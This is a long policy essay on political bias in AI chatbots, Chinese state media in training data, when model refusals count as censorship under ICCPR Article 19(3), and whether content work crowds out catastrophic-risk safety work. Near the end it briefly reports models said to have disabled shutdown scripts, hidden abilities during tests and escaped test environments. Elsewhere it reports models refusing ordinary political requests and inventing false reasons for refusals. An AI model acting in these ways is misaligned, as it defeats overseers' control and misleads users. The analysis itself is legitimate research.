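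In May 2025, Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt and started publishing its prompts. Two months later, after another change to its instructions, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI apologised. Within a week of those posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

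In all three cases, someone at the company deliberately changed how the model behaved. The results were unintended, except perhaps those of the May change, which xAI attributed to an unnamed employee. These cases differ from the steady lean the Post measured, which appears even in models whose owners dislike it.

### Where slant enters a model

Slant can enter through the training text, the people who rate answers, the developer's written policy and the standing instructions in the system prompt. The model learns from the training text first, so if those books, newspapers and websites lean one way, it starts with that lean. The Decoder's explanation for Grok depends on this effect.

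The people who rate a model's answers can add to its ideological slant. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with American opinion polls. They found that OpenAI's models trained with human feedback gave opinions closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthier people than earlier models did. This doesn't show that the raters held those opinions, because they were also following OpenAI's instructions.

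Written policy is easier to inspect, and Anthropic has published some of the character traits it rewards during training. One is that Claude should respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints", and another is that it should answer so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. Both reflect a view of how a fair adviser behaves. A libertarian might want blunter opinions, and a religious conservative might want tradition to carry more weight than progressive views.

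Changing a model's system instructions can change its answers overnight. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matched Elon Musk's public views and contrasted with its answers on many other subjects. The Decoder interprets this as a sign of deliberate intervention. The match lends some support to that interpretation, but nobody outside xAI can confirm the cause from Grok's answers alone.

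Harmlessness training in the strict sense explains only part of the political slant. The refusals to write one side's posts about transgender athletes are a much better example of its effect than ChatGPT's arguments for single-payer healthcare, which don't involve refusing anything harmful. A developer could fix those refusals completely and still have a chatbot that leans left.

### Chinese state media in Western models

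A government can also influence a model whose developer it has no power over. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traced writing coordinated by the Chinese state into the training data and answers of American models.

Researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer that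 blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what the companies' models had memorized. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included state media material.

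The researchers then trained copies of Meta's Llama 2 on additional Chinese documents to test how such text affects a model. After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, so the scripts themselves made a difference. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

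As expected, commercial models gave answers more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in both languages, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions that did not concern China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, consistent with chance. An AI judge rated the Chinese answer more favourable 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Real users' questions gave similar results.

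The last of the six studies covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourably the models tended to describe its government in the local language compared with English. This is a correlation, and people in those countries may also write differently about their governments for other reasons. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is conclusive, and that giving a small open model extra training may not resemble how a large commercial model learns.

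All of this could have happened without Beijing intending it. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that the findings don't show China deliberately manipulating American developers, and co-author Brandon Stewart told Princeton SPIA (2026) that such influence can be unintentional. As The Nightly's *China wants to shape what the world's AI knows* explains, a state that publishes a great deal for free and censors its critics will fill much of the Chinese-language web with its own account.

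The study complicates the Chinese charge, since people who use Claude in Chinese may get a *more* favourable picture of the party than English speakers do. It also weakens the case, made by some critics of "woke AI", that developers should stop interfering with political answers. A developer that doesn't interfere passes on whatever the most prolific publishers, some of them governments, wrote.

### The equivalence argument

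Some people conclude from all this that Western alignment and Chinese content security are equivalent. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every refusal policy rests on values.
2. Whatever rests on values is ideological.
3. Western alignment and Chinese content security are therefore the same kind of thing.

Every refusal policy rests on values. A developer that trains its model not to explain how to make nerve gas puts strangers' lives above the user's curiosity. Even a developer whose model refuses only what the law forbids has decided that obeying the law matters. Anthropic's researchers conceded in 2022 that a developer can't avoid choosing principles, so Western developers have little reason to dispute this premise.

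The word "ideological" has at least three meanings. It can describe anything that rests on a value. It can also describe something that reflects a set of beliefs about how society should be ordered, which is close to the definition Buyl and colleagues use. In the Marxist tradition, it often describes ideas that present a ruling group's interests as everyone's. The table applies each meaning to three refusals.

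| Refusal | Rests on a value | Takes a view on how society should be ordered | Protects those in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for nerve gas | Yes | Barely | No |
| A post against transgender women in women's sport | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
| A leaflet against one-party rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second premise is true by definition on the broadest meaning of "ideological", but that meaning also covers fire codes and speed limits, so the word is no longer a criticism. On the narrower meanings the premise is false, because the nerve gas refusal rests on a value without taking much of a position on the social order. The argument sounds strong because the premise is established with the broad meaning, while the accusation depends on a narrower one.

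Even if both systems were ideological in the same sense, it would not follow that they are equivalent. A fire code and a curfew both restrict people for the sake of some value, but that does not make them the same kind of rule.

The conclusion also fits poorly with the country experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which Chinese models protected their own government but American models did not. American training may still favour progressives.

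The flyingpenguin blog post *State media control influences LLMs* defends a version of the equivalence. It argues that American textbooks, monuments and official histories have filled the training data with a false account of George Washington, just as scripted Chinese news has filled it with the party's claims. The comparison has some force, because repetition can influence a model regardless of the source, and Waight and colleagues expect other large institutions to have similar effects. But no American ministry gives newspapers a script to print, and historians who correct the Washington myths publish freely in English. The post also concerns training text, so it has little bearing on refusals.

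People who equate Western harmlessness training with Chinese content security could drop that claim and defend a more modest one, that Western developers also impose contested values on people who never agreed to them. The transgender sport example supports this, and a developer can't answer it by calling "harmful" a technical term. A Chinese official could add that Westerners call their own values "safety" and other people's "politics", and that many Chinese people value social stability.

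Defenders of Western training can reply that their rules remain open to argument. A user can ask Claude for the best case against Anthropic's policies, and an American newspaper can test the models and publish embarrassing results. Chinese content security forbids some of the arguments that would challenge the value it protects, so nobody can easily find out how many people share that value. This reply is stronger for political rules than for the fourth charge, because a user in Kenya or Brazil who wins the argument still has no vote on what Anthropic does. It also doesn't settle which restrictions are legitimate, since a developer can publish and debate a bad rule.

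### Can a model be neutral?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be politically neutral. If that is right, developers can't use neutrality to avoid these disputes. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger, and even the ideal of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance. There are technical obstacles too, because the data and the raters bring their own biases, and a model that is balanced on average can still slant a particular answer.

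They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it, each with a drawback. For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label its answer as biased. Refusing treats both sides alike but helps neither. Presenting every reasonable view informs the user, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and weak claims may look as credible as strong ones.

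A whole system can give everyone roughly the same answer whatever it knows about them, match each user's leaning, or disclose its bias. The first two conflict. The models in the Brazilian study don't give equal answers because they adapt to the user. The eighth approach relies on people being able to choose among many models with different leanings.

Buyl and colleagues prefer that last approach. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wants democracies to let rival ideologies compete openly instead of claiming to be neutral between them. They decline to call any model biased, since that would require a neutral point to measure from. They would rather have governments require transparency and prevent monopolies than enforce neutrality, because they think officials could define neutrality to suit themselves. The US procurement order illustrates that risk, since it names only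 one ideology to avoid. But competition has not yet produced much variety. All six models in the Post's test leaned left to some degree, including the two whose owners promote them as alternatives to "woke" AI.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) makes the dispute more precise by using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between three kinds of neutrality. Procedural neutrality concerns how a rule is justified, neutrality of aim concerns what its makers intend, and neutrality of effect concerns who gains from it in practice. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably influence what people come to believe.

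Anthropic's published traits are evidence that it aims for neutrality, and its paired requests check whether the answers match that aim. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests don't measure whether the answers change readers' minds. Two equally thorough essays on opposite sides of gun control could still persuade different numbers of readers.

A developer can still get much closer to balance than most have. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers to the Post, a few years after its predecessor became the standard example of progressive bias. Not everyone will want this much balance, though. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour.

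## When is a restriction on a model censorship, and when is it protection?

Every restriction on a model rests on somebody's values, but people who disagree about those values can still apply the same test to each restriction by asking who ordered it, whom it protects, whether it withholds facts, and whether a milder measure would do. Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, contains a similar test. By that test, refusing to help make nerve gas is protection, and refusing to say what happened at Tiananmen in 1989 is censorship. Restrictions on Holocaust denial and political persuasion are harder to judge.

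The test determines whether a restriction is justified, so it can be applied without agreeing on what "censorship" means. A restriction that fails the test is unjustified no matter who chose it, and if a state required it, it is also censorship in the narrow sense.

### The Article 19(3) test

Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions and the freedom to seek, receive and share information. A government may never restrict opinions, and it may restrict expression only if the restriction is "provided by law" and is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.

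The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains these conditions. According to McGonagle's *Human Rights Committee* (2011), the Committee is the group of independent experts that monitors the treaty, and its comments are the leading guide to interpreting it. A restriction counts as law only if it is accessible to the public, is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct, and doesn't give officials unlimited discretion. The government must show a specific threat and a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and that threat. It must also choose the least intrusive measure that would work.

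Two Canadian cases show how the Committee applies these conditions. In one, Quebec had banned outdoor commercial signs in English to protect the French language. The Committee found the ban unnecessary because Quebec could have protected French without banning English, for instance by requiring signs in both languages. In the other, a school district moved a teacher who had published antisemitic writings to a job outside the classroom. The Committee accepted the transfer as necessary to protect the rights and freedoms of Jewish children in the district.

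### What binds the United States and China

States that ratify the Covenant must give it effect in their own law. The Committee reviews their reports and considers complaints from individuals if the state has agreed to that procedure, but it cannot enforce its conclusions. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its main articles don't take effect in American courts without further legislation. An American user therefore can't sue under Article 19, even if the government orders that a chatbot not respond.

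China signed the treaty on 5 October 1998 but has not ratified it. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, explains that the treaty's specific provisions therefore don't yet bind China, although as a signatory it must act in good faith and not defeat the treaty's purpose. In its reply to a UN review, reproduced in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Universal Periodic Review* (2024), China said of several treaties that the date of ratification depends on when "the relevant conditions in China are in place". Critics can therefore cite an international standard against a Chinese rule that fails the test, but the failure alone doesn't prove that China broke a treaty.

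Hong Kong and Macao are exceptions because the Covenant remains in force in both (Zhu 2014, *The ICCPR Reporting Procedure in Special Administrative Regions of China*). An order to restrict a chatbot would have to meet Article 19(3) in Hong Kong, but not across the border in Shenzhen.

### The weaker duty on companies

The Covenant binds states, while the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights cover companies. They call on every company to avoid infringing people's rights and to deal with any harm it contributes to, whatever national law requires. According to Privacy International's *United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011, but they are not formally binding.

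Companies don't pass laws, so the closest equivalent to "provided by law" is a published rule that a user can read before asking a question. The other conditions are easier to apply. A developer can name the harm it wants to prevent, explain how an answer would contribute to it, and look for a response milder than refusal.

The Principles also recommend consulting the people a company's decisions may affect. Anthropic's public consultation on a constitution was a small step in that direction, though only Americans took part.

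When national law conflicts with human rights, the Principles tell companies to obey the law and still honour those rights as far as circumstances allow. A Chinese developer can't ignore the Interim Measures, but it could read vague rules narrowly, refuse openly instead of inventing an answer, and switch off its political filters for foreign users. When Ablove and colleagues tested five Chinese chatbots from within the United States, the filters were still on in all five.

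### Six cases

The table applies the four questions to a model that refuses each kind of request.

| Request | Who ordered the restriction? | Whom does it protect? | Does it withhold facts? | Would a milder measure do? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factual question about Tiananmen in 1989 | The Chinese state, through developers | The ruling party | Yes | There is no harm to prevent | Censorship |
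| A lawful protest flyer | In China, mainly the state; elsewhere the developer, or nobody | Mostly the government that the flyer criticises | No, but it withholds help | Yes, a warning about risks | Unjustified, and censorship if a state requires it |
| Help with a mass-casualty weapon | Mostly the developer | The public | Yes, technical ones | No | Protection |
| Holocaust denial where it is a crime | An elected legislature | Jewish people | No | Often, a factual correction | Protection, if narrow |
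| One-sided political persuasion | The developer | Voters, and the developer's reputation | No | Usually, a label or a limit on mass sending | Unjustified for one text, doubtful for mass messages |
| False voting information | The developer, and some election laws | Voters | No | Only if the user is honestly mistaken | Protection |

China could cite national security or public order to justify restricting accounts of Tiananmen, but it would have to show how an account of events 37 years ago threatens either one today. The UN Human Rights Committee considers using security laws to withhold information of legitimate public interest that does not harm national security incompatible with the Covenant. The Chinese rules also refer to "harming the national image", but preventing that is not one of the aims for which the Covenant allows restrictions.

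Article 19 also protects the protest flyer well. The Committee lists pamphlets, posters and banners among the means of expression the article covers. In a South Korean case, it found that national security did not justify restricting a statement that supported a labour dispute and a national strike. Public order may justify rules on making speeches in a particular public place, but those rules are no reason for a model to refuse to write the words.

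The Oversight Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to demonstrate about events in China or Saudi Arabia, which Australian law allows. But Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) reports that Cheng Fangwei, a University of Sydney student who had joined pro-democracy protests there, was arrested after returning to China and secretly sentenced to six years in prison. A model therefore has a good reason to warn some users about the risk, but refusing to help them takes away their choice of whether to accept it.

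Refusing to help with a mass-casualty weapon is the easiest restriction to justify, because the deaths would be irreversible and protecting other people's lives is clearly one of the listed aims. The only requirement that is hard to meet is the Committee's demand for a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. Most people who ask about nerve gas are probably students or novelists, so refusing any one of them usually prevents no harm. But a developer can't tell which user is planning an attack, and a narrow refusal has little effect on the others, because the model can still explain the gas's history, its effects and the treatment for exposure. A filter that also blocks a doctor's question about antidotes restricts more than necessary.

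The Committee's statements on Holocaust denial are in tension. In 1996, it upheld France's conviction of Robert Faurisson, an academic who denied that the Nazis had used gas chambers to murder people, because his statements could strengthen antisemitism. In 2011, it wrote that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant. Article 20 of the Covenant also requires states to prohibit advocacy of racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

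The best way to reconcile these positions is to allow a ban on denial that stirs up hatred, but not on every mistaken claim about the past. In Germany, a model can decline to write denial propaganda and still explain what deniers claim and why they are wrong. The German ban differs from China's law against defaming "heroes and martyrs", although China could compare the two. The German ban protects an established fact, while the Chinese law can punish a historian for an unflattering but accurate account.

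Political persuasion is one-sided, and the Committee counts canvassing as protected expression. It has also criticised limits on the number and type of written materials that campaigns may distribute. A government would therefore have trouble defending a law that copied OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages. OpenAI could reply that a chatbot, unlike a pamphleteer, can write a different message for each of a million voters. That concern is serious, but a label or a limit on automated sending might address it without a ban. A request for a single essay in favour of tax cuts doesn't raise it. A model that writes persuasive posts for only one side, as several did on transgender athletes in 2024, also discriminates by viewpoint.

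False voting information differs from persuasion because it can stop people from voting. A developer can justify refusing to write 10,000 text messages with the wrong election date by citing the right to vote, which the Covenant also protects. The Committee accepts limits that protect voters from intimidation or coercion, and extending this to deception about the date is a small step. The Committee does not accept limits on political debate, including calls to boycott a vote that isn't compulsory. A rule against false voting information should therefore cover when, where and how people vote, not arguments about candidates. Google's 2024 restrictions on Gemini went much further, because they also withheld true answers to voters' neutral questions.

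### Published rules and unpublished lists

Users need to be able to read a rule to adjust to it. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and usage policies, and Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, so an outsider can compare a refusal with the written rule. China publishes the Interim Measures and the standard, including exact pass marks for refusals, which is more than American developers usually disclose about their thresholds. But the companies and regulators keep private the keyword lists and test questions that define which specific subjects are forbidden under a phrase such as "national image".

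Developers have a good reason to keep some details secret. If Anthropic published everything its weapons classifiers look for, attackers could word their requests to avoid detection. A Chinese company could give the same reason for keeping its keywords secret, since users already write "May 35th" to get around filters for 4 June.

A Western developer can publish a rule against helping to make nerve gas without publishing the detector used to enforce it, and an attacker would learn almost nothing useful from the rule. Secrecy matters much more to the Chinese restriction on describing the killings of 4 June 1989, because anyone who read a published version would learn that there had been killings, which is part of what the restriction is meant to hide.

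Western developers aren't fully open either, since the major American ones don't publish all their training data or filter settings. Publishing a rule also does little for users if the model follows a different one.

### Refusals without reasons or appeal

Users of Western models often can't learn why a model refused their request. In the Oversight Board's tests, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick often replied only that it couldn't help. Other models gave reasons that were probably false. Eight of the ten models sometimes claimed that they couldn't create material targeting particular political leaders but created it at other times, and the Board could find no policies against such material. DeepSeek-V3 refused to create a flyer about the Saudi government, partly citing supposed "international norms regarding interference in sovereign states".

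An invented reason can do more harm than no reason, because the user may believe that a neutral rule applies to everyone and stop asking. These answers don't show that the companies lied, since a model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the real cause.

The Board recommends that AI companies publish policies on how they respond to government demands that conflict with human rights law. When a legal restriction, company policy, formal request or informal pressure affects an answer, the company should tell the user, naming the restriction and the country behind it. The company should also test whether a model has accidentally learned to follow restrictive laws, and explain its safety measures to businesses that build products on the model.

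Companies can give notice when a filter blocks an answer, because the software can record which rule applied and the company can display it. Trained refusals are harder to explain, because nobody may know whether a particular one came from policy, human ratings or censored text in the training data. For those, developers would have to run comparisons like the Board's and publish the patterns. If the model made up a specific reason for the notice, users would get another false explanation.

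The Board's experience with Meta suggests that companies can do better when the cause is known. The Board recommended that Meta tell users why it removed their posts, including when a government had asked for the removal, and Meta did so in 2024. The Board has a stake in spreading this approach, because its job is to apply human rights standards to Meta's decisions, and Meta funds it through a trust. Its advice on notifying users is still sensible.

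Appeals are weaker still. The United Nations principles call for a complaints process that users know about and can use, with predictable stages and a fair hearing. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic accept appeals from people whose accounts they close, but a user who objects to a single refusal can usually only click a thumbs-down button and receives no decision. Services with hundreds of millions of users could not review every refusal by hand. A developer could review groups of similar complaints and publish what it changed, much as Meta changes a general policy after an Oversight Board ruling on one post.

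### Whether users can go elsewhere

A refusal matters less to a user if another service will help. An Australian who couldn't get a critical flyer from Claude Sonnet 4 in March 2026 could have used Grok 4 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash, which never refused to write one for the Board. But users need to know they have that choice. Someone using a bank's assistant or a writing app may not know which company's model it runs on, let alone be able to change it.

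In mainland China, every general chatbot open to the public must pass the same filing, so users who switch providers gain freedom only to the extent that the new company's filter is looser. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots there. Some people reach foreign services through a virtual private network (VPN), software that can get around the national firewall, but this is becoming harder. Human Rights in China reports that Kuai Lian, a well-known VPN, announced in April 2026 that it was ending its mainland operations after frequent, widespread disconnections.

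Open-weight models also give users a way around restrictions, even in China. The Interim Measures don't cover a person who runs a model privately at home, and anyone with the necessary skill can retrain the weights. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Few people have the equipment or knowledge to run a large model, so this helps programmers much more than the general public.

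Users' ability to switch models makes excessive caution about politics more tolerable, but it undermines the case for protecting the public with a weapons restriction that only some developers adopt. If one developer's model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent but a free model explains it, the refusal inconveniences honest users and barely slows an attacker.

The UN Human Rights Committee asks states to prevent private media groups from becoming so dominant that they reduce the diversity of sources and views. The same concern applies to AI. A small developer that declines all political requests leaves users with plenty of alternatives. If three companies supplied nearly every chatbot and all declined such requests, they would restrict political speech much as a law would.

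### National security and public order

A Chinese official could object that the test supports content security, because national security and public order are on the treaty's list. In the 2024 review, China defended Hong Kong's national security law as an exercise of every country's right and duty to protect its security. It also said that it protects online speech and manages the internet "in accordance with the law".

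However, naming a listed aim meets only one of the conditions. The Committee has written that governments may never use Article 19(3) to silence advocacy of multi-party democracy or human rights. It also rules out banning a website merely because it criticises the government or the political system. Following domestic law is not enough either, because that law must itself satisfy the treaty. International Campaign for Tibet's *ICT condemns China’s repression in Tibet, troubling “Ethnic Unity” law* reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged China in February 2026 to stop using vague security provisions against the peaceful exercise of rights. The objection is much stronger for a false rumour that is driving an attack on a minority neighbourhood. A narrow, temporary restriction on repeating that rumour could well pass the test, even in a country that misuses public order as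 a justification in other cases.

The reply still depends partly on accepting the Committee's authority. Article 19 of the treaty doesn't mention multi-party democracy, and China, which hasn't ratified the treaty, can reject the Committee's interpretation. The Committee also doesn't defer to governments on whether a restriction is necessary, though they often know more than outsiders about a threat. This makes abuse harder, but could occasionally lead the Committee to reject a restriction that a real emergency required.

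### Does the test assume liberal values?

The government in Beijing held no UN seat when the General Assembly adopted the Covenant in 1966, so it had no part in drafting a test that gives individual speech such weight. In a statement on signing the treaty, it later accepted that human rights are universal but added that their observance must take account of each country's conditions. It stressed subsistence and development as essential rights for a large developing country (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Signing of the International Convention on Civil and Political Rights*). In June 2026, a new action plan promised citizens extensive rights "as prescribed by law", according to Xinhua's *China to further improve citizens' civil, political rights protection mechanisms* (2026).

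The charge of liberal bias is partly right. Anyone who thinks social harmony matters more than open political competition will reject the Committee's special protection for multi-party democracy. But more than 170 states have ratified the Covenant, including many outside the West, and China chose to sign it. The Committee also requires that restrictions based on morals not come from a single tradition, which limits Western moral rules as well as Chinese ones. Western countries also disagree among themselves. Germany bans Holocaust denial, but a similar ban would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

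Several verdicts need only modest assumptions. Someone who values stability above elections can still think a government should publish its rules, identify the harm and use the mildest measure that works. The Tiananmen restriction fails by those standards alone. But the verdict on a leaflet calling for an end to one-party rule depends on valuing political competition, and no neutral procedure can settle whether one should.

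### A company's freedom not to speak

A developer might answer that nobody can require it to write protest flyers. The UN Human Rights Committee says that freedom of expression includes the freedom not to express one's opinion. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives this right to individuals, not companies, but American developers may have similar protection under the First Amendment.

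This is a good reason not to make every refusal illegal, but it is a weaker defence against criticism, because the UN principles give companies responsibilities beyond their legal duties. It also fits some refusals much better than others. A developer that announces "our model doesn't write campaign material for anyone" and applies the rule to everyone has made an open choice, and users can decide whether to use the model. When a model writes flyers against Donald Trump but refuses to write them against Xi Jinping, and no published rule explains why, it is hard to call the difference the company's expression, since the company may not even have known about it.

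Such cases may also involve a restriction that nobody ordered. The model may have learned caution from censored websites, or from news reports about arrested protesters. The UN principles partly cover this, because under them a company's omissions count as well as its actions, and it should look for harm it didn't intend. A developer that finds the pattern and leaves it in place has made a choice it can fairly be asked to justify. Until the developer finds the pattern, there is no such decision to judge, though the user loses the same help.

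## Does content work crowd out work on catastrophic risk?

Content work probably takes some attention away from catastrophic risk in China, where a developer must pass content tests before it launches a chatbot but mostly decides for itself whether to test for dangerous abilities. (Catastrophic risk means very large harm from AI, such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or people losing control of a system.) In the West, safety teams seem to have lost more staff and computing power to commercial products than to content work. Content work there has most clearly hurt work on catastrophic risk politically, because some officials came to regard "safety" as another word for censorship. The evidence is indirect in both places.

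### What would count as crowding out

Content work crowds out work on catastrophic risk if a developer or government that did less content work would do more work on catastrophic risk. A company that employs 100 people on content and five on weapons risks might have employed only five on weapons risks anyway, so the staffing ratio alone doesn't show crowding out. If the company hires ten more people for content, and its weapons-risk team ends up four people smaller than it would otherwise have been, the crowding out is 40%. If the hiring doesn't change the size of that team, the crowding out is zero. The weapons-risk team may even benefit if the new staff build a filter it can also use.

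The claim that content work crowds out work on catastrophic risk would be weakened if companies that cut back on content work did no more about catastrophic risk than before. It would also be weakened if companies of similar size and wealth tended to do a lot of both or little of either.

Content work could crowd out work on catastrophic risk in four ways. It could use up safety staff and computing power. Content rules could take up the time of compliance departments and senior managers. Disputes over content could change what people understand by "safety" and reduce political support for it. Finally, people could mistake a model's refusal scores for a measure of its overall safety and stop looking for dangers that refusals don't affect.

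The opposing view is that content work and work on catastrophic risk help each other. A developer can train the same kind of filter to catch insults or nerve gas recipes, and a team that has learned to write one set of rules can write another. A regulator that already has test procedures and the power to stop a launch can add new tests.

| Channel | China | The West |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing power | Too little public data to judge | Products look like the main competitor; data on content are thin |
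| Compliance and management attention | Probably some crowding out | Little sign of it in the law; no good data on managers' time |
| Meaning and standing of "safety" | Mixed: gives catastrophic risk an official home, but blurs promises | Some damage, more to the name than to the work |
| Measurement | A serious gap, because a pass covers neither weapons tests nor loss of control | A serious gap for agents, though leading developers run other tests too |

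### Nine developers compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a rough check on whether content work crowds out work on catastrophic risk. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, and its panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 2026. The "current harms" grade is the closest to content work because it draws partly on benchmarks of harmful output. "Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and "existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control.

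| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | F |
| xAI | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Companies with better grades for current harms also tend to have better grades for the other two, whereas we would expect worse ones if content work regularly displaced the rest. Converted to points on the American scale, the grades for current harms and existential safety have a correlation of about 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match.

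Mistral, a French company, came last overall, though it didn't have to pass any Chinese content test. The reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, whose chatbot Grok has had some of the loosest content rules in the industry. So a company can neglect catastrophic risk for reasons other than content work.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud fit the crowding-out view better. They matched or beat four of the other companies on current harms but failed on both measures of larger risks. Still, nine companies is a small sample, and a rich or careful company may do well at everything. The current-harms grade is also only a loose measure of content work, because it includes privacy, watermarking and military use.

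### Catastrophic risk in Chinese policy

China's most detailed official treatment of catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which doesn't bind companies. The standards committee TC260 produced both the framework and the standard that lists the 31 content risks, under the CAC's guidance.

The first edition of the framework, in September 2024, already raised the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. A year later, Framework 2.0 added more on weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes its warning that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260 recommended removing sensitive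 data on these subjects from training sets, as China already requires for political material. It also suggested "circuit breakers" that would let people stop a system in an extreme situation.

TC260 then released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses models that reportedly disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The committee also calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks, and asks whether AI that improves itself could develop beyond human control.

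TC260's framework still covers content and politics. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, points out that the framework lists, alongside the catastrophic risks, illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security. TC260 also counts other countries' export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, because they can cut off the supply of chips.

Sheehan and Singer concluded that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and didn't expect that to change. They also expected China to turn the framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would with similar guidance. There are early signs of this. In May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies told developers of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.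 According to The Standard, China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

President Xi Jinping also called for measures "to forestall loss of control" at the World AI Conference in July 2026 (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*). In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She thought it was still unclear whether Chinese leaders share Western safety researchers' concern that a model's own goals may go wrong. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group noted that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

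Some official advisers also rank these risks low. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but made it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term (*AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter by the consultancy Concordia AI). That judgment could explain the lack of binding rules even if content work leaves officials enough time to write them.

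### Pledges and company practice in China

China has no close equivalent of the government institutes that test models in Britain and the United States. The nearest is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began in February 2025, as China was starting to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described it at the time as a loose network of leading research institutions with no secretariat or executive body. Such a network can represent China at conferences but has no power to stop a model's launch.

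Company promises have been weak too. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that companies renewed the December 2024 safety pledge under CnAISDA in 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but that DeepSeek did not take part. None of the Chinese companies that signed an earlier international pledge in Seoul had fulfilled it, though compliance was patchy elsewhere too. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still had not published a safety framework, which states the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

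Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is state-backed and doesn't run a leading commercial chatbot, worked with Concordia AI to write the best-developed Chinese framework for frontier AI risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Dongrui Liu, Yi Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to assess models for risks including cyberattacks, strategic deception and self-replication.

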